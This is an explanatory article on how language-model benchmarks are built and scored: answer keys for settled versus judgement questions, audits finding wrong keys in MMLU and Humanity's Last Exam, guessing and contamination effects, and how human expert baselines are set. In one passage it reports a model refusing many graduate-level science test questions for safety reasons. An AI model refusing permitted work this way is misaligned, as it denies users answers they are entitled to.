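# Benchmarking language models on questions with settled answers and on questions of expert judgement

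## What separates a settled answer from a matter of expert judgement?

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some questions have an answer that anyone can check, such as the product of two numbers. Others ask for the kind of advice that people pay a doctor or a finance director to give, and two good professionals may answer them differently. A score of "90% correct" is clear on an arithmetic test, but on a test of medical advice someone first has to decide whose opinion counts as correct.

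### The parts of a benchmark

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent an ability. One of their examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

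Each problem in a benchmark is called an item, and the answer key lists the answers the benchmark counts as correct. The score is usually the share of items on which the model matches the key, so a model that gets 180 of 200 items right scores 90%. The items are a sample of the questions someone could have asked. Bean and colleagues point to exams that forbid calculators, where examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on those problems would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

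Researchers often want to compare a model's score with a human baseline, which is the score of a defined group of people on the same items under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the model, and testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a test of general abilities, but a test of surgical advice needs a baseline from surgeons.

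A human baseline depends on which items are chosen as well as on who answers them. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of short tasks that people should find easy, four people attempted each of 315 candidate items with pen and paper, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The benchmark kept only items that at least three of the four people solved, so its final baseline could not have been below 75%. On the 136 items in the final benchmark, 494 of 544 answers were right, or 90.8%.

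*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, has no human baseline. Its developers argue that a baseline would depend on how experienced the people tested were, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that there is no natural choice for these conditions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review compared models' results with people's.

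### How an answer gets settled

A settled question is a test item whose correct answer people can establish independently of the grader's opinion. In arithmetic, calculation is enough to show that 17 times 24 is 408, and a grader who thinks otherwise is wrong. A theorem needs a proof, a chain of steps that other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can verify one at a time.

If a question asks for a program that sorts a list of names, the grader can test the program by running it on some lists and checking the output. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models that mark other models' work, gives calculators and compilers (programs that turn source code into something a computer can run) as examples of the automatic checks available for maths and code. A test settles only what it covers, though, since a program can sort ten lists correctly and still crash on an empty one.

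A record or an observation settles many factual questions. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) computed the right answers to its questions from 45,441 experimental records on perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells, and had language models mark 4,530 free-text answers. When the graders could not see the computed values, the questions were just as settled, but agreement for the strongest graders fell to a kappa of 0.557, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Supplying passages of evidence barely helped (0.576).

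An answer can also depend on an event that has yet to happen. The question "Will the central bank raise interest rates in March?" has no settled answer in January but has one in April. Some outcomes, however, are never observed. In an interview with Ritholtz (2021), in *Transcript*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the example of a bail judge, who may hear that a released defendant went on to commit a crime but will never learn whether a defendant held in jail would have done so.

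If a test has a correct answer key, we can tell, without seeing the key, that two experts who disagree cannot both be 100% correct. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a method for checking graders on this fact in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*. Agreement doesn't show that experts are correct, since two who give identical answers may both be wrong.

### Why some questions stay open

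A judgement question is one on which competent experts can defend different answers, though some answers are still better than others. Corrada-Emmanuel's inference fails for such questions because two experts can disagree without either being wrong.

Kahneman made a similar distinction. He kept the word "judgment" for cases with "room for reasonable disagreement", and said that where computation is appropriate, people who differ are making mistakes. He also separated judgement from taste. He told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, whereas an insurance company does want its underwriters to price the same risk in much the same way. His view is stricter than the definition above because he treats the spread between underwriters as error, as if there were a right premium that they overshoot or undershoot. That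 seems the better description for a price or a probability. It fits less well when the right course depends on what a particular client or patient cares about, since there may be no correct answer for the experts to miss.

Sometimes a question stays open because information is missing. Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, name two sources of uncertainty in a doctor's reasoning: facts that are unavailable when the doctor has to decide, and the lack of any evidence-based recommendation. The first arises, for example, when an emergency doctor has to act before the blood results come back.

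In other cases, all the facts are known, but they support different choices. An operation may lower one risk and raise another, and no measurement can determine how much worry a patient should accept to avoid a scar. Other problems have more than one good solution. Two plans for launching a product in Spain can differ on almost every point and both be sound.

Some answers to questions of expert judgement are still unacceptable. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 413 business questions, which 47 experts wrote from cases they knew at first hand. The researchers hold that such tasks have no single perfect answer but do have a professional standard, and that practitioners can recognise work that meets it. The author of each question also listed five to ten things a good answer must do. For a German staffing decision, one of these might be to involve the works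 council, which represents employees, and a plan that skips this step is bad even if it is well written.

### One patient, two questions

A case from thyroid medicine can involve both kinds of question. Suppose a 70-year-old woman has a neck scan for some other reason, and it shows an 8-millimetre lump in her thyroid, the gland at the front of the neck. The scan shows no spread to the lymph nodes, and the lump is well inside the gland, away from the windpipe and the nerve that controls the voice.

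Suppose a doctor takes cells from a lump in a patient's thyroid with a fine needle, and a pathologist examines them under a microscope and diagnoses papillary thyroid cancer, the most common type of thyroid cancer. A needle sample can be inconclusive, and pathologists sometimes misread one. But the question of what the lump is still has a settled answer, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong about the tissue and other pathologists can look at the same slide.

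A patient with a papillary microcarcinoma of the thyroid can have an operation now or wait and have regular scans, which doctors call active surveillance. *Clinical Trials of Active Surveillance of Papillary Microcarcinoma of the Thyroid* (Miyauchi, 2016) reports on 1,235 patients who waited. At ten years, the tumour had grown by 3 millimetres or more in 8% of them, and 3.8% had new spread to the lymph nodes. Patients who had surgery at once had similarly excellent results, but patients chose their own treatment, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Surgery can injure the voice nerve or the small glands that regulate calcium, while waiting means years of scans and living with a known cancer.

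Specialists disagree on whether to monitor small, low-risk tumours of this type or remove them surgically. Sugitani, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *Active Surveillance Versus Immediate Surgery*, asked Japanese hospital departments in 2018 what they advise. Qin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active surveillance or surgical resection?*, asked hospitals in southern China much the same question in 2025.

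| Advice for the same diagnosis | Japan, 134 responses (Sugitani and colleagues) | Southern China, 36 responses (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery preferred | 36 (26.9%) | 17 (47.2%) |
| Waiting preferred | 42 (31.3%) | 6 (16.7%) |
| Both offered, no preference stated | 52 (38.8%) | 13 (36.1%) |
| Other or no answer | 4 (3.0%) | 0 |

Neither survey is a random sample. Only 11.4% of the Japanese institutions replied, though the surgical departments among them handled 72.4% of the thyroid cancer cases in the national surgical database for 2017. The Chinese hospitals all belong to one regional alliance. Still, no option has a majority in either survey. Guidance on who may wait also differs. According to *Treatment hotspots and controversies in papillary thyroid microcarcinoma*, international guidelines allow surveillance for tumours up to 10 millimetres, while the Chinese expert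 consensus allows it only up to 5. The woman's tumour is 8 millimetres, so whether a benchmark marked "wait" right or wrong would depend on which of these documents it used as its answer key.

Some answers are bad under either document. In *Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma in the Era of De-Escalation*, Gomez-Ramirez, Arranz Jiménez and colleagues (2026) count older patients with a single, well-defined tumour inside the gland as ideal candidates for observation. They call observation inappropriate when the tumour is close to the voice nerve or the windpipe, or has reached the lymph nodes. Recommending observation may therefore be indefensible if the same tumour is a centimetre away from where it was in the original patient. Telling the original patient that they need no more scans would also be poor advice, because observation depends on rigorous follow-up.

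### Format and subject are poor guides

Multiple-choice items can test expert judgement as well as settled answers. One example is the script concordance test, which Nseir and colleagues gave to 521 medical students in Lille. Each item describes a patient, proposes a hypothesis and adds a new piece of information. The student rates how the new information affects the hypothesis on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Students earn marks for agreeing with a panel of experts, 12 of them in cardiology and 10 in gynaecology, who answered the same items.

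*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows the opposite combination, free-text responses to questions with one correct answer. The researchers took multiple-choice questions, removed the options and let models answer in their own words, keeping the correct option as the reference. They used only questions that still had a unique answer without the options. They would have to drop "Which of these animals is a mammal?", for example, because it would then have thousands of right answers.

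A question's subject is also a poor guide to whether its answer is settled. The solar-cell records settle scientific questions, and the biopsy settles a medical one. *Judging the Judges* names medicine and science as open-ended domains where automatic checks do not exist, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) claims more broadly that programs cannot verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks. This is fair for long, open-ended work, but a question can be settled even when no program could check it. For example, the answer to "who signed this lease?" may be in a paper file.

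### The boundary moves

Whether a question is settled depends on what people can establish, which changes over time. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For more than 350 years, mathematicians could offer only an informed opinion on whether it was true. The theorem had been true all along, but a benchmark could not have put it in an answer key until Andrew Wiles completed his proof in 1994.

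Evidence can also settle one part of a judgement question and leave the rest open. When Miyauchi's trial began in 1993, doctors were largely guessing how often small thyroid cancers grow if left alone. There is now an estimate of 8% over ten years, but the patient and surgeon still have to weigh whether that chance of growth justifies an operation.

Professional standards change too. Gomez-Ramirez and colleagues describe how twentieth-century surgeons routinely removed the whole thyroid and followed up with radioactive iodine, even in low-risk cases. A good surgeon today would lose marks on a test that took its model answers from that period. Diagnoses can also be reclassified. Pathologists used to count a tumour type known as NIFTP as a cancer. Researchers described it as a separate entity in 2016, and *2025 American Thyroid Association Management Guidelines for Adult Patients* defines it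 as a very low-risk growth.

The scoring methods follow from these differences. With an answer key, the grader checks each response against a list of accepted answers, which may contain errors. A reference panel is a group of experts whose own answers serve as the standard for a judgement question. If a later event will show who was right, the grader waits for it before marking the answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for marking a free-form answer. In a blind pairwise comparison, the grader chooses between two pieces of work without knowing who or what made them.

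## How are settled questions scored, and how often is the answer key wrong?

Graders can mark a settled question by checking which option the model chose, comparing its short answer with the key, running its code on test inputs, or checking its proof with software. All of these methods depend on material that people prepared beforehand, and audits of two well-known benchmarks have found that this material was often wrong.

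### From matching letters to checking proofs

Multiple choice is the simplest format to score, because a script only has to compare the model's letter with the letter in the key. But the right answer is among the options, so a model may pick it without being able to produce it.

Short-answer questions have no options to choose from, so a correct answer can take many forms. If the key has "1/2", a script that looks for an exact match will mark "0.5" wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an audit of a script with this fault. Adding equivalent wordings to the list of accepted answers changed 46 responses, across 10 questions, from wrong to right. No response changed from right to wrong, because a longer list can only accept more answers, but each addition could also let a wrong answer pass.

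Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 hard academic questions, about three quarters of which ask for a short answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 outside contributors and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A language model compares each response with the answer key, so that a decimal can match an equivalent fraction.

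Graders score code by running it on sample inputs and comparing the results with expected outputs. Programmers call these checks unit tests. Many coding benchmarks give credit only if the program passes every test, so a program that passes nine out of ten gets no credit. Someone writes the expected outputs, and if that person types 221 instead of 212 as the Fahrenheit value of 100 degrees Celsius, a correct program fails.

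A proof can be checked without a stored answer. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. People translate each problem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and an AI system has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget. If the translation leaves out a condition, a system could earn credit for proving the wrong statement.

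### Guessing and sampling error

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test with four options per question. If it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, it will get a quarter of the rest right by luck:

0.70 = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

Solving this gives *k* = 0.60. Out of every 100 questions, the model knew 60 and guessed 10 of the other 40 correctly.

This correction assumes blind guessing. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, it will guess right half the time, and the same 70% means it knew only 40% of the answers. Models can also get clues from the options. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, cite a 2024 experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which models that saw the options without the question still beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases.

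A score also depends on which questions the test happens to include. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. For a model that scores 80% on it, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95% of these intervals would contain the model's true score.

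Larger tests give narrower intervals, but halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions. On the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 25.3%, give or take 1.7 points. The same model may answer a question differently on a second run. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend repeating runs and comparing models on the same cases.

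None of this accounts for mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, making the test ten times as long with the same error rate will narrow the interval around the score but won't correct the error in the score.

### The same exam in a different format

Lasik and colleagues tested how far multiple-choice scores depend on the format. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, including some English versions, and gave them to 21 models. Each question had five options. The researchers could alter 68% of the questions in one of four ways:

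- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 4" as options. The model now had to name the true statements itself, and an incomplete set earned nothing.
- Some questions have an option such as "C and D are correct". The researchers removed it and asked for every correct answer.
- In other questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct".
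- If a question made sense without its options, they removed them and asked for a free answer.

In the first three groups of questions, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original versions and 47.0% on the altered versions. The average for seven general-purpose models fell from 62.6% to 25.7%. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on the free-answer questions, which another language model marked.

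Blind guessing explains little of that fall. With five options, correcting for guessing lowers the score by less than 6 points, from 77.3% to 71.6%. Some of the altered questions are also harder. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Doctors would probably lose marks on these versions too, so the 30-point drop doesn't show that 30 points of the original score were undeserved.

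The changes in ranking are harder to explain away. Gemma-3-12B beat LLaMA3-8B by 13 points on the original questions but lost to it by 10 on the altered ones. A hospital choosing between them by score would pick a different model depending on the test's format.

New question formats can introduce new shortcuts. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the altered Polish questions, which Lasik and colleagues traced to its tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct". The instructions also affected scores. In an earlier version of the benchmark, they included a sample answer that some models tended to copy. When the researchers removed the sample and restricted models to valid answers where they could, Meditron3-70B's average score on unaltered questions rose from 16.8% to 55.8%.

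The researchers conclude that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, which did not include the leading commercial ones.

### Where keys come from

Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, from virology to law. Students collected the questions from free online sources such as practice exams, so errors in those sources or in the copying can make the answer key wrong.

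Humanity's Last Exam commissioned new questions instead and offered $500,000 in prizes. Contributors had to supply an answer and a detailed solution. Each question first went to several leading models. A short-answer question was rejected if any model solved it, but a multiple-choice question could stay if only one did, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed this test, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to refine them but were not expected to verify every solution in full.

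Keeping only the questions that models get wrong raises the proportion with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have a wrong answer in the key, and models solve 80% of the other 970. The filter removes 776 good questions and leaves 194. Nearly all of the 30 faulty ones survive, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The error rate in the key rises from 3% to about 13%.

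*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, provides some evidence of this pattern. Seventeen groups with domain experts reviewed a shuffled list of the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. They recommended changing or removing 16 of the hardest questions and 5 of the easiest.

### Auditing MMLU

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) is the main audit of MMLU. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. They asked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. They traced questions to their original sources where they could.

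"Are We Done with MMLU?" found faults in more than 9% of the questions it checked. The sample took the same number of questions from each subject, but the subjects differ in size. Adjusting for this, the paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have a fault. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 virology questions sampled. About a third of the 100 had a wrong answer in the key, and others were unclear or had more than one correct option.

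Some errors are easy to confirm. In one logic question, the key lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although both formulas mean that F and L are true and C is false. Other faults come from missing context. Many law questions are based on American law but don't specify it, so a British lawyer could give a sound answer that would be marked wrong.

The auditors did not always agree with each other either. In the five subjects where Gema and colleagues measured agreement on whether a question was faulty, kappa ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 (perfect agreement) for formal logic. The estimated error rate therefore depends on expert judgement, more so in some subjects than in others.

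### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam reports two audits that its organisers ran before release, each on 200 questions. Students from leading American universities solved the questions in full, and the organisers discussed any apparent errors with the students and the question's author until they reached a consensus. The paper gives an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% after the second round.

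FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, found a higher error rate for chemistry and biology in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only questions in those subjects with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos links the errors to the rule that questions had to be ones leading models answered incorrectly. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

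In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the benchmark's makers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if a single reviewer's objection was enough to count a question as faulty. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that others had missed. The makers also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders will struggle to find in the literature.

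The point about single reviewers is good and may explain much of the gap. The point about unpublished experiments is weaker, because even though a contributor may well be right about what happened in their lab, a question isn't settled enough for an answer key if nobody else can confirm the answer. 18% is still a high rate for a test whose questions are supposed to have unambiguous, easily verifiable answers.

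*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well people and models can judge physics reasoning, found similar problems in the benchmark's physics questions. Researchers closely reviewed 99 short-answer questions and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible.

### What a wrong key does to a score

If the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 50 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A weaker model could score higher if it has learned the 50 wrong answers, perhaps because the test was in its training data. If it also answers 96% of the other 950 questions correctly, it will score 96.2%.

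| | Perfect model | Model that has learned the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on 950 sound questions | 950 | 912 |
| Matches on 50 questions with a wrong key | 0 | 50 |
| Reported score | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Questions answered correctly | 100% | 91.2% |

The weaker model scores higher, but it has to be fairly strong itself for this to happen. A model that got only 90% of the sound questions right would score 90.5% and still be behind.

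Gema and colleagues found signs that something like this may have happened. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often, which the researchers take as possible evidence of memorisation. Some of these matches have another explanation, because a model can still arrive at the key's answer when a question is unclear or has two correct options.

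Faulty questions also changed rankings. Llama 3.1 405B matched the key on 57% of all 100 virology questions and ranked 16th. On the sound questions alone, it scored 93% and tied for first.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions, their answers or both. If a model would otherwise get 70% right but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, its expected score is 73%. McKinney and colleagues note that public benchmarks may end up in training data even if they were new at release. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for this reason. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably learned the public ones.

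Lasik and colleagues tested for contamination with a quiz in which a model tries to pick out the original wording of an exam question from among rewritten versions. They used Polish exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. If models had memorised the older exams, the contamination estimates should have been much lower for 2026, but they were not. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimate was 8.6% to 9.5% for 2015 and 9.6% to 10.5% for 2026. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the large drops on altered questions, though the quiz covered only the questions, and a model might have seen the answers elsewhere.

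A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Leading models passed 90% on MMLU some time ago. An estimated 6.49% of its questions are faulty, so a gap between 92% and 94% could come entirely from how two models answered those questions.

A stricter scoring rule can restore some of the differences between models' scores. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the set of short tasks that most people find easy, the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a task counted only if the model succeeded on every repeated attempt and every closely related version, their average fell to 85.8%, and individual models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

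### Correcting the key

Researchers can also repair a benchmark. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question and answer, and several models attempted it eight times to show where they consistently disagreed with the key. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to the faulty items, and other experts chose between the proposals. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 needed no change, 1,143 were revised and 689 remain uncertain.

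One repaired question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having one model draft text and another accept or reject each piece. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that computer chips introduce tiny rounding differences. But the acceptance rule uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to each piece. If the models are the same, that ratio is 1 and every piece is accepted, so the revised answer is exactly 1.

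Scores rose on the corrected benchmark. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the items whose question or answer had changed. The seven models in the main comparison stayed in essentially the same order, so the errors here had lowered scores without much effect on the ranking.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards the score, so the revisions don't show that 46% of the original answers were wrong. Some of the gain may also come from clearer wording. The models' attempts helped to flag errors, so reviewers may have looked hardest at the answers that differed from the models'.

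Models can still help find errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of 69 disputed answers in the key, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The 63 wrong answers make up only 1.2% of the questions, far below the estimate by Gema and colleagues, who also counted unclear questions. Comparing models' answers can't reveal a wrong key that the models have all learned.

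An answer key also depends on expert judgement, since someone had to decide that each answer was correct. But for the speculative decoding question, reviewers could work through the formula, find the error and correct the answer without deciding whose opinion carried more weight. Anyone who doubts the new answer can check it the same way.

That was not possible for the 689 uncertain items. Zhai and colleagues put an item in this group if resolving it would take unusual assumptions, outside sources or expertise they lacked, or if experts still disagreed about it. They published these items separately, with a note on the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

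## How do models compare with human experts on settled questions?

On several well-known tests of settled questions, the best language models now score higher than the experts who took them. The meaning of these results depends on who the experts were and how researchers tested them. A chemist who has 15 minutes for a question outside their speciality will do worse than one who has a week and a good library.

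### What a human baseline should report

Reports that give a human baseline often leave out the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports for 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing models that work with images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human and model versions of the test, and to justify any unusual summary of the human results, such as the top score instead of the average.

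Each of these details can change the result. In a group of five experts, one who misreads the instructions can lower the average by up to 20 points. People on a flat fee may give up on a hard question sooner than people who get a bonus for each correct answer. Some will leave a question blank where a model would guess, unless they are told there is no penalty for wrong answers.

A model's score also depends on how it is tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives two scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, many of which the model refused to answer for safety reasons. The score was 93.18% when a second model answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, with two settings changed, on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system copes with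 unfamiliar environments. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the people who run the benchmark measured 63%.

### Average, best or pooled experts

Researchers also have to decide whose score to use when experts' results differ. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, faced this choice with FrontierMath, its benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in March 2025 in which about 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. The teams had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The winners received $1,000, and participants who won no prize received $150.

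| Standard | Share of the 23 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-medium | 22% |
| Best teams | about 26% |
| All teams pooled (at least one team solved it) | 35% |

The model solved five problems (22%), slightly more than the average team and one fewer than the best teams (26%). Together, the teams solved eight problems, including all five that the model solved.

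Pooling favours people because it gives them eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. If every team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the teams together would solve 81% of them (1 − 0.81⁸). They actually solved 35%, so different teams must have solved many of the same problems. The average favours the model, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced subjects. A team with the right specialists would probably have scored more than 19%. Epoch AI estimated human performance on these problems at between 20% and 30%.

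It then reweighted the results to estimate a baseline for the whole benchmark, which has a different mix of easy and hard problems. This gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the pooled teams. But the same calculation predicted 37% for o4-mini-medium, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human estimates may be too high as well. On the other hand, the time limit probably lowered the human scores. The model needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

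The right standard depends on what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to hire a mathematician or use a model should compare the model with one typical mathematician. Someone testing whether a model can do mathematics that no person can should compare it with the pooled score, and that comparison would be fairer if each specialist had several days.

### How GPQA tested its experts

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has one of the most widely quoted human baselines. This 2023 benchmark has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The aim was to write questions that experts could answer but other clever people could not, even with a search engine.

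One of GPQA's creators describes how its questions were written and tested in a post on an NYU website. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also attempted it. The budget allowed roughly 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 for each expert check and 20 for each non-expert attempt, or two hours in all, at almost $100 an hour. The whole dataset cost about $120,000. Non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

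The experts who checked the questions got 65% right. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34%. Blind guessing would score 25%. By the guessing formula from the previous section, the experts' score is equivalent to knowing 53% of the answers and the non-experts' to knowing 12%.

GPQA's creators then read all the experts' responses. In a quarter of the cases where an expert had disagreed with the key, the expert said they had made a mistake or described how they had made it. A quarter of 35% is nearly 9%, and adding this to 65% gives 74%, the other figure often quoted as GPQA's human baseline.

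The experts scored 65% under test conditions. The 74% figure estimates how often they agree with the answer key after recognising their careless mistakes, which is useful for judging the quality of the questions. It is a poor baseline for models, because their scores are not corrected in the same way.

### When experts miss a third of the questions in their own field

An expert can miss a question because the question is bad or because the expert is wrong. According to the NYU post, up to about a third of the original questions could contain mistakes, though the true share is probably lower. Experts can also miss sound questions because even specialists in the same subfield know different things. A biochemist who studies protein folding may never have needed the details of a reaction that a colleague uses every week.

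The post discusses one physics question that had both kinds of problem. One expert pointed out that its wording was technically wrong, and one of its formulas contained an error. The other expert answered it incorrectly but then admitted to a careless mistake, because checking which options met certain conditions would have led to the intended answer. A physicist who wrote in later agreed that the intended option was correct. So an expert's wrong answer doesn't prove that a question is faulty, and it can still be possible to work out the intended answer when a question contains mistakes.

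The 65% is therefore the score of a typical specialist with 15 minutes and no colleagues to ask. It is a poor measure of what the field as a whole knows, since whoever wrote each question presumably knew the answer. It also suggests that some of a model's advantage comes from breadth. A model trained on text from across organic chemistry can outscore a chemist on questions from ten subfields and still do worse than that chemist in one of them.

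GPQA Diamond's questions, like those in *Humanity's First Exam*, were chosen partly by how people had answered them. A question was kept only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts got it right or one did and the other made a clear mistake. labindex, a site that catalogues benchmarks, gives the experts' score as 81.3%. The selection rule guaranteed that the experts would score at least 50% and the non-experts no more than a third. A fair baseline would need new experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

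GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%. Most comparisons use the experts' scores of 65% or 74%, which come from the larger and less carefully filtered set. GPT-6 Astra is also well ahead of the experts' 81.3% on Diamond, a score that the selection rule probably raised. These results suggest that the best models now beat a typical specialist at short multiple-choice science questions. The data don't show how they would compare with a specialist who had a whole day for each question.

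### Accountants and Claude Opus 5

Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train and test AI models, compared models with professionals on tasks closer to office work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 accountants to do four tasks based on the month-end close, when a company checks and finalises its accounts for the month. Each accountant had to search a company's files, find the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. These questions are settled because the files determine the correct figures.

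The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores on individual tasks ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. It took less than 10 minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. The model cost $0.21 per marking criterion met, compared with $10.35 for an accountant.

Models quickly overtook the accountants on these tasks. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. However, Qwen3.5-122B, a recent model that came top in the study of Polish medical exams by Lasik and colleagues, still scores below the accountants' average.

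All 12 participants, whom Barton calls junior, were licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years of experience. Their scores were low partly because Mercor had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models. The tasks contain requirements that are easy to overlook, and one missed number can make many later ones wrong. For example, if seven of the ten figures in a table depend on an adjustment hidden in an email, an accountant who misses the email but does everything else perfectly scores 30%. The task authors had predicted average scores of 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one.

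The accountants also had no coworkers to ask and had never seen the company's files. In a real job, someone who has closed the same books for two years knows where the odd items are. The study did not test client communication or deciding which questions to ask, and Barton says the results do not mean accountants are replaceable.

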